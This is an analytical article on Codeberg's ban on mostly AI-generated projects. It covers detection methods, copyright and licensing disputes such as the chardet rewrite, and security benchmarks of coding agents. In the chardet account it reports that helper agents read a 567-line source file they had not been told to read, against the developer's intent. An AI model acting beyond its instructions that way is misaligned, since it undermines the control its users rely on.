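A smaller project, the social network software wafrn, has enforced a stricter rule in roughly the same way, by talking to contributors. cyrneko, one of its maintainers, described its ban on AI contributions in a post written before Codeberg's vote. When something about a pull request seems off, the maintainers ask the contributor whether they used AI for any of it. They reject the change if the contributor says yes, and discuss whether they believe the answer if the contributor says no. If they later find that they accepted generated code, they rewrite it and exclude the person who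 sent it. cyrneko had counted no generated pull requests since the ban began, and one user who may have used an LLM to write bug reports.

The count of zero includes only what the maintainers noticed, so it would miss a contributor who lied convincingly. cyrneko answers that perfect detection isn't the aim and that no project drops its other rules because some people break them. That is a fair reply for wafrn, where somebody reads every contribution before accepting it, but Codeberg's moderators don't read the code that people upload, and they couldn't. They also have a harder question to decide. wafrn can reject a change once a contributor admits to using AI, but Codeberg's moderators would still have to determine whether the whole project is mostly AI-generated.

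Several people in the Zig forum expected the rule to work mainly by deterring developers, with hardly any enforcement. They may be right, since someone about to upload a generated project can read the Terms and go to GitHub instead. Nobody would record that decision, so the number of removals will be a poor guide to the rule's effect.

### Recognizing generated code

The easiest evidence to find is what developers and their tools disclose. A commit message can end with a trailer, a line in a fixed format that gives information such as a co-author's name. Some coding agents add a trailer naming themselves unless the user turns this off. The LLVM proposal encourages contributors to note significant AI use in the commit message, the pull request or wherever else they normally indicate authorship. But a trailer shows only that an agent took part in a commit, not how much it wrote, and a developer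 can delete the trailer before uploading the commit.

Configuration files are another clue. Developers who work with agents often keep a file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions on how to build the program and what style to follow. Such a file shows that someone expected an agent to work there, but not how much the agent wrote, and some maintainers use one to tell agents to stay away.

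Style can also be a sign of AI generation. A participant in the Zig forum described generated pull requests full of emoji, with messages that claimed improvements the changes didn't contain. Pace can be another sign, such as a new repository gaining 20,000 lines in an hour, although a developer who moves an old project to Codeberg produces the same pattern. These signs are good for identifying careless users, but they will miss anyone who tells the LLM to write plainly and commit in small steps.

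Statistical detectors are meant to work without such clues. One kind runs the code through a language model and measures how predictable each symbol is, on the theory that an LLM tends to predict another LLM's text better than a person's. Another is a classifier trained on many labeled examples of human and generated code. Code is difficult for both kinds because the grammar of a programming language leaves few choices, good programmers deliberately write predictable code, and formatting tools remove many personal spacing and layout habits. A detector trained on the output of last year's models may also do worse on this year's. Detectors usually assess one file or function at a time, so someone still has to combine the results for a whole project.

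Even a good detector would cause trouble at Codeberg's scale. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of its 300,000 repositories are mostly AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would catch 27,000 of the 30,000 mostly generated repositories and wrongly flag 13,500 of the other 270,000. One third of its 40,500 flags would be false.

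The same detector would look much better in a test with equal numbers of human and generated samples, where only about one flag in nineteen would be false. Codeberg has a much larger share of human-written projects that the detector could wrongly flag, so moderators can learn little from a balanced test's accuracy figure until they know how common generated projects are on the site. If the true share were 3 percent instead of 10, nearly two flags in three would be false. If it were 20 percent, about two in eleven would be.

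Checking all 40,500 flags by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 6,750 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Deleting the flagged projects without checking would remove 13,500 that broke no rule. On these assumptions, Codeberg had good practical reasons to decide against large-scale scanning, regardless of how its users would have felt about it.

A detector could be more useful once someone has reported a repository. Suppose 60 of every 100 reported repositories are mostly generated. The detector would flag 54 of those and 2 of the other 40, so about one flag in 28 would be false. That estimate is too optimistic, because the detector may well flag the same handwritten projects that readers mistake for generated ones. The result would still be one piece of evidence for a moderator to weigh, and a weak one if the developer can explain the code.

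All these methods work best against people who aren't hiding their use of AI, which gives developers an incentive to hide it. If two projects are equally AI-generated, a moderator will have more evidence against the developer who leaves the agent's trailers in place, as the LLVM proposal would encourage, than against the one who strips them out. Codeberg noted in its announcement that some people already instruct LLMs to hide their traces. The rule gives them another reason to do so, and it gives honest developers a reason they didn't have before.

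Concealment would also hurt users and maintainers. A user may reasonably want to know that an LLM wrote a program's password handling, and a maintainer who knows that a change is generated can review it with that in mind. If the rule leads developers on Codeberg to stop labeling generated code, both lose that information. Codeberg could reduce the harm by promising that disclosure alone will never lead to removal, or by treating concealment as worse than use, but it announced neither in July. The guidelines help a little, since disclosure is fairly safe for an old project, a small script or a program with a real community. The incentive to hide AI use is greatest for new, large projects with one developer, which are the ones Codeberg most wants to find.

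### The record up to December 2026

The public record up to early December 2026 contains no removals under the AI-code rule and no appeals. Codeberg has not publicly replaced the July lists with anything more definite or explained how it will measure "mostly". Moderators may have written to some developers privately, and developers who then moved their projects quietly would have left little trace. A large wave of removals would be hard to miss, though. Developers argued about the rule for weeks even though nobody had lost a repository, and anyone who did lose one would have had good reason to speak up.

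In August, *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reported that the makers of the Helium web browser had taken down the copies of their repositories they kept on Codeberg. This was the departure that drew press attention. Because it was voluntary, it shows that the new terms can drive a project away, but not how moderators apply them.

Sakkinen's question about Puu OS would have been a good first test because it set the clause directly against the third list. Sakkinen posted several more times in the thread, but no reply from Codeberg appears there.

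## The copyright and licensing reasons

The first reason the members gave in the clause is that mostly generated projects have "an unclear copyright status". The full text, which Borisov quotes, refers to two other requirements in the Terms of Use but doesn't explain what is unclear. Perhaps nobody owns the code, in which case anyone may use it and a free-software host has little reason to object. Or perhaps somebody other than the uploader owns at least part of it, in which case the uploader had no right to license that part. Codeberg added in its announcement that people use LLMs to strip copyleft code of its license.

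### Who owns generated code

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this by trying to register a picture that, by Thaler's account, a program named the Creativity Machine had made on its own. Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) reports that the Copyright Office refused to register it, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) cautions that the Court could still take up the human-authorship requirement in a later case.

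Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the case doesn't decide much for a developer who gives an agent instructions and edits the result. The Copyright Office addressed that situation in its January 2025 report on whether AI output can be copyrighted. It concluded that prompts alone, with the tools then available, don't give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. People keep their rights in what they wrote themselves, in their creative changes to the output, and in their creative selection or arrangement of it.

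The artist Jason Allen is contesting the point about prompts in court, over a picture he made by instructing an image generator hundreds of times. In January 2026, the government asked the judge to rule for the US Copyright Office without a trial, in the office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

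In the Copyright Office's view, Mara owns the 1,500 lines of her photo renamer that she typed, but she probably doesn't own most of the 3,500 lines the agent wrote. If she rewrites a generated function in her own way, she may own her version. Jonas spent two months reading and correcting generated weather software. He may own his corrections, but he gains no rights in the rest by reading it.

German law probably leads to a similar result. The German Copyright Act protects "personal intellectual creations". Its section on software implements an EU directive and requires a program to be its author's own intellectual creation. The directive doesn't protect ideas or principles. Someone who only tells an agent what a program should do has therefore contributed nothing that copyright covers, but someone who shapes the code itself can be its author.

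An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law* guessed that the word "mostly" is meant to ensure that a project has enough human input for the uploader to hold the copyright under German law. This would explain the wording, but neither country's law sets a threshold at half. Copyright can protect 200 original handwritten lines in a 10,000-line program, but those lines don't extend protection to the other 9,800.

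A lack of ownership weakens copyleft licenses most, because an author can attach conditions to copying only where copyright would otherwise forbid it. If Mara puts a copyleft license on her partly generated program and a company copies only the generated lines into a closed product, she probably can't stop it. She can if the company also copies lines she wrote herself. The company may not know which lines were generated, so a mixed program keeps some protection. A fully generated program may have none, and its copyleft license is then largely unenforceable.

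In the Haskell community's thread *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a participant asked for legal advice on what happens when copyright doesn't protect parts of a code base, and thought this could matter to projects that try to forbid certain uses. Projects under permissive licenses have less to lose, since their licenses require little beyond credit.

### Whether ownerless code fails Codeberg's license requirement

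On a strict reading, generated code may not meet Codeberg's requirement for a free license, because a license is a permission from the copyright holder and generated code may not have one. In *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools*, Ingo Klöcker (2025), a developer at KDE, which makes a free desktop for Linux, asked whether something without copyright can have a license at all.

But Codeberg's own guidance undermines the strict reading. Codeberg explains in its licensing guide that it requires a license because copyright law would otherwise forbid other people from reusing the work. That prohibition doesn't apply to code that has no copyright. In its answers to users, Codeberg also suggests that people who don't care about copyright in their work use a public-domain declaration, such as the Unlicense or Creative Commons Zero (CC0). Someone who downloads a handwritten program under CC0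 has practically the same freedom as someone who downloads a generated program that nobody owns.

A declaration also deals with most of the uncertainty about ownership. If Mara applies CC0 to the generated files, she gives up whatever rights she has, and CC0 includes a broad fallback license for countries where an author can't give them up completely. The files are then free to use whether or not a court would have considered her their author. In *You can choose the copyright license*, Dr_Jeff quotes the Terms of Use's examples of acceptable licenses, which include those on the Free Software Foundation's list. Both CC0 and the Unlicense are on that list.

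The possibility that nobody owns generated code is a weak reason for Codeberg to refuse it, even if Codeberg wants software with enforceable copyleft. Its guide recommends copyleft wherever possible and suggests a permissive license only for short or unimportant programs. This is only advice, and Codeberg hosts permissively licensed projects of any size.

### Code that belongs to someone else

An LLM can also reproduce code from its training data. If Mara's agent reproduces a distinctive function from a copyleft program and she publishes it under CC0, CC0 has no effect on that function, because she can't waive another author's rights. Anyone who copies it from her could be infringing without knowing it. This would defeat the purpose of Codeberg's license requirement, and the seriousness of the problem depends on how often it happens.

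Early measurements of how often AI-generated code reproduces or closely resembles existing code range from about 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021), Albert Ziegler of GitHub found verbatim snippets from the training data in about 0.1 percent of the suggestions Copilot made to GitHub employees. Most were passages that many programs repeat, such as standard text at the top of a file. In *LiCoEval* (2024), Weiwei Xu and colleagues asked 14 models to complete functions from real open-source projects, given their opening lines and descriptions. Between 0.88 and 2.01 percent of the results were strikingly similar to existing code, and most models did badly at naming that code's license, especially when it was copyleft.

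Neither figure applies directly to a project that an agent writes today. The models are old, and the second test made copying more likely by starting from functions that already existed. But even a low rate adds up over a large program. Suppose that 1 percent of generated functions closely match someone else's code and that each match is independent of the others. A fully generated script with 20 functions would have an 18 percent chance of containing a match. A program with 1,000 functions, 490 of them generated, would contain about five on average and would almost certainly contain at least one. The risk depends on the amount of generated code rather than its share of the project, yet by count of functions, the AI-code rule forbids the script and allows the larger program.

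The best-known US lawsuit over AI-generated code has not decided whether near-verbatim copies infringe copyright. Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, and gave examples of the Copilot assistant reproducing their code almost word for word without their names or license terms. They relied on a provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing such information. On September 16, 2026, a federal appeals court rejected this claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the court that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. By this logic, cutting the author's name off a photocopy can violate the provision, but writing out the text from memory without the name doesn't.

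The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, so the judges did not decide whether a near-verbatim copy infringes. The judges also declined to consider the programmers' argument about training, because the programmers had not raised it properly. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling by claiming in its headline that the court "saves AI Training". CCIA is a technology industry group that had filed a brief on GitHub's side, but its article acknowledges that generated code can still lead to copyright liability, and that close similarity can be evidence that someone removed the notices.

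A German court has been less favorable to AI companies. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, that both these copies and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, and that OpenAI was responsible, not the users who typed the prompts. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal. It also concerned lyrics that appear on many web pages, and a model is less likely to have memorized a function that exists in one small repository. Still, the ruling is a better guide than the American case to the law Codeberg operates under.

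Codeberg runs a smaller risk than its users. The US Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that a service provider isn't liable for its users' infringement unless it meant to contribute to it, as Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports. EU law generally protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Codeberg can therefore wait for a complaint from the owner of the copied code, as it would with handwritten code.

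People copy code too, and several developers have asked why an LLM should face a stricter test. In the KDE discussion, Klöcker described learning to program mostly by reading other people's code and applying its patterns, and saw a problem only where an AI quotes code literally. Justin replied, in *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools*, that studying code and then writing one's own isn't copying. Justin is right, but this doesn't show that everything an LLM writes is a copy. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux distribution, has had a similar debate. In *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, Christian (2026) pointed out that a court compares the two files when one human author accuses another of copying, and saw no reason to treat a file from an LLM differently.

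The comparison is legally sound, but someone who writes code by hand has an advantage. Tomás generally knows whether he pasted his four lines from another project and can tell Mara, but she doesn't know where her agent's code came from and can't reliably find out by asking it. She can search for matching code before publishing, which will find verbatim copies but may miss reworked ones. The worry about unclear status therefore has some merit, though it applies to any project that contains generated code.

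### Whether training was lawful

Some developers object to generated code because they consider the training illegal. Whether training is lawful is a separate question from whether a particular output is. If an AI company broke the law by copying repositories to train a model, that alone doesn't make a loop the model writes an infringement of anyone's rights. Lawful training also doesn't give a developer permission to publish a long passage that the model memorized.

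US courts judge training under fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Albert Vaca Cintora, a KDE developer whom Klöcker quotes, expected it to cover training on code because of AI's benefits to society. Christoph Cullmann, another participant, doubted this and thought such a result would leave no copyright protection at all. Courts have ruled both ways so far. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, but that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in September 2026 against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test the ruling's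 reasoning in such cases soon.

Germany has no general fair-use rule, as Klöcker noted. It has specific exceptions, including one for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The Munich court held that this exception didn't cover the lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized. Training could thus be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, even if the resulting code is the same.

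Some free-software developers want a model's output to carry the licenses of its training data. One participant in the Debian debate imagined a model trained only on compatible copyleft code. All of its output would count as derived from that code and carry the same license. Christian doubted that Debian could declare this, since courts and legislatures decide what counts as a derivative work. It would also be odd to credit thousands of programmers for a spelling correction or a routine loop.

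Thorsten Glaser proposed another version, under which anything made with a generative model could be no freer than the model itself. Ansgar (2026), in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, answered that this would force Debian to drop the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and the LLVM compiler toolkit, along with everything that depends on them. Codeberg's members avoided this result by banning only projects that are "mostly" AI-generated. But that limit is hard to justify on copyright and licensing grounds, because if a model's training really tainted its output, even a small amount of that output would be a problem.

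SourceHut made the moral version of the complaint when it announced its own restrictions, saying that AI companies take open-source code against its authors' wishes, disregard the licenses, and charge for access to models that give little back. *Histomat of F/OSS* quotes Hong Minhee, who favors a different remedy. Hong wants LLMs to train on free code but objects to companies keeping the resulting models as private property, and proposes new licenses that would cover models as well. The plan's weakness is that these licenses would also depend on copyright. If training is fair use, an AI company doesn't need the license and can ignore its conditions.

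### The chardet rewrite

In July, Codeberg described "license laundering" as "generating" copyleft code out of an LLM's training data so that it loses the obligation to share. Developers had been arguing since March about a case involving chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim had adapted it from Mozilla's code in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a copyleft license that lets any program use a library but requires changed versions of the library itself to stay under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012.

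Blanchard wanted chardet to become part of Python's standard library, which comes with every copy of the language, but its LGPL license was an obstacle. Changing a license usually requires the consent of every contributor (tuananh, 2026, *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*), and Blanchard had concluded in 2021 that it was impossible. In late February 2026, he had Anthropic's Claude write a replacement in five days, starting from an empty repository, and told it not to use the old code. He released the result on March 2 as chardet 7.0.0, under the permissive MIT license.

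Two days later Pilgrim reappeared to object. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes both sides. Pilgrim argued that Blanchard had no right to change the license, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because Blanchard knew the original so well. The new version wasn't a "clean room" rewrite, in which one team studies the old program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Blanchard answered that a clean room is only a way to produce an independent program, and that measurements showed the new version was independent.

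Blanchard later published the records of the work in *chardet rewrite controversy*. They show that Claude had learned chardet's source code in training and could describe its design from memory, with errors. Blanchard had also directed it to a few old files that he had written almost entirely himself. On February 27, after Claude had finished the part that detects encodings, helper agents it had started read a central file of 567 lines without being told to. Git attributes 510 of those lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. Blanchard conceded that the agents' reading of the file was exactly the kind of exposure he had wanted to avoid.

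His evidence of independence is still fairly strong. JPlag, a program for finding plagiarism in code, measured a maximum similarity of 1.30 percent between versions 6 and 7, down from 80 percent between versions 5.2 and 6.0, when Blanchard carried the detection code over unchanged. The average similarity between versions 6 and 7 was 0.04 percent, but this means little because the average between versions 5.2 and 6.0 was also low, at 3.30 percent, as Blanchard had added a great deal of other material.

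Even a low maximum similarity doesn't rule out a derivative work, because similarity checkers compare text. Corbet gives the example of a Lisp translation of chardet, which would share hardly any text with the original but which most people would consider derived from it. Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is more persuasive. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the result with the highest confidence, while the new one passes the text through twelve stages in sequence. He also found the same basic techniques in detectors that Google and a Mozilla developer had written independently.

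Lawyers who commented mostly took Blanchard's side. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL whom Willison (2026) quotes, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, since nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in it. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, a lawyer who specializes in open source, considers this probably right. On March 24, chardet moved to 0BSD, a license that doesn't require credit, and the change covered all earlier 7.x releases. Blanchard said this sidestepped the question of whether anyone owns generated code. Meeker points out that the change has no bearing on Pilgrim's objection, because no new license could remove Pilgrim's rights if some of the old code had survived.

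Part of the anger was about the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that the mistake was to ship a supposedly independent program as the next version of the old one. Blanchard agreed that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy, but he wanted chardet's users, who download it 130 million times a month, to get the faster version automatically.

The dispute produced no court ruling, and Blanchard acknowledged that no court had yet decided a case about an AI-assisted rewrite. Willison observed that a clean-room rewrite used to take several teams weeks or months, and that coding agents can do a version of it in hours. Blanchard agreed that the fear for copyleft was legitimate, but noted that free software itself grew out of rewrites, beginning with GNU's replacement for Unix. Meeker doubts that many companies will bother, because maintaining a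 private replacement usually costs more than complying with the license.

"Laundering" is a fair word for copying protected code and hiding its origin. It is less fair for writing new code that does the same job, which copyright has long allowed. In both cases, though, an author who chose copyleft to keep improvements public loses out. Codeberg has good reason to care about that loss, but its rule is badly suited to preventing it. If chardet were on Codeberg, the clause would forbid version 7 because it is mostly generated, though the informal guidelines would probably spare it because it has an active community and a long history before LLMs. The clause would allow a handwritten project with one laundered function. A rule against using AI to move copyleft code to a weaker license without its authors' consent would address the problem more directly, and it would not affect Mara's photo renamer.

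## The security reason

The second reason in the clause is that mostly AI-generated projects "have little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code". "Harmful" could describe a program built to steal passwords, or a legitimate program with a mistake that attackers can exploit. Borisov paraphrases it as "harmful or malicious code". Codeberg made no separate argument about security in its announcement; the closest was its complaint about projects generated without meaningful human oversight.

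### Malicious code and honest mistakes

For harmful code, the clause refers to an existing rule, § 2 (1) 5 of the Terms of Use. If "harmful" means malicious, the new clause adds little. Someone who hides password-stealing code in a photo renamer breaks the existing rule whether they wrote the code themselves or had an agent write it. Missing safeguards are not the problem in that case, because the author wants the program to do damage.

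The word "safeguards" fits accidents better. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can exploit, and its author usually doesn't know it is there. Testing and careful reading are the safeguards that might find it. If the clause means accidents, the risk is real, but handwritten programs have vulnerabilities too, and a host that removed every program with a vulnerability would have few left. Security is therefore a good reason for the rule only if mostly generated programs are clearly more dangerous than other programs.

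### How generated code goes wrong

Suppose Mara's agent adds a feature that imports photo albums as zip archives. The program saves each file in the album's folder under the name it has in the archive. This works on every album Mara tries. Then an attacker sends her an archive containing a file named "../../.bashrc". Each pair of dots means "go up one folder", so the program leaves the album folder and overwrites a script that runs whenever she opens a terminal. A check on the file name would have stopped this. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a document importer with the same flaw and points out that checking whether a program works can't reveal it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites research in which LLMs writing C often left out defensive checks.

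Another danger comes from packages, ready-made pieces of code that a tool downloads by name from a public registry. An LLM sometimes invents a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails. But an attacker who learns which names LLMs tend to invent can register one and fill it with malicious code, and the next agent that comes up with the name will download it. A developer can then unknowingly publish a program that steals passwords. Attackers also register misspellings that people type by mistake, but a developer who knows the usual packages is more likely to notice a strange one. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) mentions invented libraries as an error that developers who now review generated code were never trained to expect.

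Some mistakes lie outside the program's logic. On March 31, 2026, a security researcher noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The package included a 59.8 MB file containing roughly 1,900 source files and 512,000 lines. *VibeGuard* (2026) counts this among the harms of vibe coding, because people had publicly described Claude Code as built almost entirely that way. The connection is weak, since the immediate cause was a packaging setting that a person could just as easily have got wrong. Checking the list of files before the release would have caught the mistake, whether a person or an AI made it.

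Developers may skip that check because they trust the tool. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites evidence that developers trust generated code too much and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

### What recent agents write

Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one from its project, and asked an agent to write that code again. The task had three versions: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

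The researchers tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four Chinese models: GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. The agents produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks, but code that also withstood the attack in only 16.4 to 25.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. The agents did best on memory safety, such as checking that a program doesn't read past the end of a list, where they succeeded in 34.3 percent of attempts. They succeeded in 14.6 percent of attempts that depended on rejecting bad input and 0.7 percent of those that depended on withholding information. A careful programmer adds bounds checks out of habit, but has to think about how people will use a program to decide what it should keep secret.

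These figures don't mean that three quarters of generated projects are vulnerable, because each task involves code where a project's own developers had already made a mistake, and the researchers favored the harder cases. No programmers attempted the same tasks for comparison. Claude Fable 5 also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them. The benchmark does show that a working program from a current agent may well have a serious vulnerability, and that the person who requested it would get no warning.

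Two of the results bear directly on Codeberg's rule. First, every model's share of secure solutions was at least as high when it rebuilt a large part of a project as when it filled in one function. Second, adding a sentence to the instructions asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only from 18.0 to 19.1 percent. What the developer asks for can therefore make a large difference to security, and it can't be seen from the share of a project that was generated.

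The security of an agent's code also depends on the code around it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill gaps at 20 places in real C and C++ projects. They tested each task with similar code elsewhere in the project either secure or insecure. All five models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3) did worse when that code was insecure. The share of solutions that avoided the vulnerability was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91 to 42 percent. In a separate test with 96 tasks and three of the models, insecure code in unrelated neighboring programs lowered the share by only 3.4 points.

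An AI agent working on an old project tends to copy its existing coding practices. Codeberg's informal guidelines are lenient toward projects with a long pre-LLM history, but that history makes new generated code safer only if the old code was sound.

### Comparisons with human code

Neither benchmark shows how well programmers would have done on the same tasks. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared published code instead. The researchers searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool and matched the code below each comment with older, probably human-written code of similar size from the same project. A static analyzer, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of likely AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code.

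Many of those alerts concern harmless clutter, such as unused variables. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. But developers had chosen to keep this AI code, often after editing it. It also dates from 2025 or earlier, and much of it came from ChatGPT. The comparison is reassuring about AI code that someone maintains, but it provides little evidence about a program that an agent wrote and published while its owner was away.

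Improta and colleagues got a less favorable result with older models. They took 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had LLMs write new versions from the descriptions. In Python and Java, the generated versions had more security findings, and more severe ones, but in C the human versions had more high-severity findings. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) questioned whether an earlier version of this study was fair, since an LLM that sees only a function's description and opening line arguably has a different task from the person who wrote the original. They also describe two experiments with programmers. In one, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and in the other the assistant did no harm. They conclude that the research comparing people with LLMs is contradictory.

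### Browne's defense of generated code

Theo Browne, a video maker who had donated to Codeberg shortly before the vote, thinks the security reason is backwards. According to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, he argues that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on tuning that improved everyone's generated code at once, while a weak programmer improves only through years of experience. He asked viewers in his chat whether a random package generated with current frontier models or one by a random below-average developer was more likely to be secure, and about 90 percent chose the generated package. Browne said he would have chosen the developer's package a year earlier, before Claude Opus 4.5 changed his mind.

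The poll measures what Browne's viewers believe, and nobody inspected any packages. His claim could be true, and the nearly equal high-risk rates that Mao and colleagues found make it plausible, but none of these studies tested below-average programmers. Such programmers are also a low standard for code that strangers will install. A weak programmer who needs three months to finish a program by hand might publish ten in that time with an agent. Even if each had half as many vulnerabilities as the handwritten program, users would face five times as many in total.

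Browne also notes that Claude Code and Codex refuse to build openly malicious software, while only the law stops a person from doing so. That is a fair reply if "harmful" means malicious, though a determined criminal can ask for innocent-looking parts and assemble them, or write the program by hand. These refusals don't prevent accidents, such as an agent leaving out a check on a file name, because no one has made a malicious request.

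He adds that banning LLM-assisted fixes wouldn't stop outsiders from using LLMs to find security holes in the code on Codeberg. This is true, but the clause doesn't ban such fixes in a mostly handwritten project.

### Finding and fixing bugs with AI

LLMs have a better record of finding bugs in other people's code. When SourceHut announced its restrictions, which are stricter than Codeberg's, it conceded that LLMs find real bugs, including security bugs, and that this has made open-source software more robust. It still lets developers use LLMs privately for security analysis if they write the code themselves. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* also reports that LLM tools increasingly find unknown vulnerabilities, even in programs that human experts had examined closely or that other tools had already tested with random input.

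The same ability works on generated code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code just after writing it, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9 percent of cases. A different model may catch more, since models fail on different tasks. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best of the six models solved 113 of the 450 tasks securely, but 198 tasks were solved securely by at least one model.

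Repair is harder. In *SecProbe* (2026), agents tried to identify and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks. The best setup, with GLM-5.3, succeeded completely in 28.33 percent of its runs, although most agents made partial progress. If Jonas has an agent search his weather software for vulnerabilities, he will probably learn something useful, but the agent's fix may not work.

### Authorship or review

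*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating AI authorship from human involvement. It covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, and records who wrote each line. For each commit, it counts the new security findings from Semgrep, a static analyzer. The last column below applies its rates to a 25,000-line program, the size of Jonas's.

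| Type of session | Lines written by the agent | Share of sessions | New findings per 1,000 lines | In 25,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | None | 25.0% | 0.12 | 3 |
| Collaborative | Some, but under 99% | 33.9% | 0.15 | about 4 |
| Vibe coding | 99% or more | 41.1% | 0.47 | about 12 |

Collaborative sessions had almost the same rate of security problems as human-only ones, and the rate jumped only where people wrote practically nothing. This suggests that AI authorship is not the main danger, and that human involvement protects a program even when an agent writes a good part of it.

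The evidence is indirect, though. Baumann and colleagues recorded who wrote each line but not whether anyone read it, so a session counts as vibe coding even if the developer studied every line afterward. Vibe coders corrected their agents about as often as other users did. They kept more of the agents' output, 65.0 percent against 55.9 percent in collaborative sessions, which could mean less scrutiny or better output. The three groups may also have been writing different kinds of software.

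Together with the other studies, this makes lack of review a better predictor of risk than AI authorship, though probably not a strong one by itself. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents' secure solutions involved more security planning, coding and testing than their insecure ones, so an agent may have checked a program that no person has read. The risk also depends on what the program does. The generated bank script reads one person's own files and gives an attacker few openings, while a server that accepts requests from the whole internet gives many.

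Codeberg's clause doesn't take any of this into account and has no exception for reviewed code. It allows a web server that is 40 percent generated, even if the generated part checks the passwords and nobody has read it.

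## Server load, hardware prices and energy

Members gave only copyright and security as reasons in the clause, but Codeberg devoted far more of its announcement to resources. It complained of crawlers that slow its servers, projects that use a lot of computing for very few users, rising disk prices, and the electricity and water that data centers consume. In *L'anti-GitHub européen dit non au code écrit par Claude et Codex*, Bada (2026) attributed the vote as much to economic constraint as to ethical choice. SourceHut raised similar concerns about resources when it restricted LLMs a month later, but said that politics and ethics mattered more.

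A rule about what people may upload can't lower all of these costs. It is most likely to reduce costs from projects stored on Codeberg's own disks, and least likely to reduce those from crawlers, which come from outside.

### Crawlers

An AI company that wants Mara's photo renamer as training data can run "git clone" once to get every version of every file in one compressed download. Git stores an unchanged file only once, however many commits follow. The company can then do the rest of the work on its own machines and fetch only the new part when Mara adds something.

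A crawler that follows links makes the server do much more work. If the repository has 40 files and 200 commits, Forgejo has up to 8,000 web pages for them, one for each file as it stood at each commit, and most are identical to their neighbors. Forgejo also offers each version as plain text, with its history, and with a note of who last changed each line, which brings the total to as many as 32,000 pages. If visitors can also filter the bug list by open, closed or all bugs and by any combination of eight labels, and sort it in eight ways, a list of twenty bugs can have 6,144 addresses, and a ninth label would double that number.

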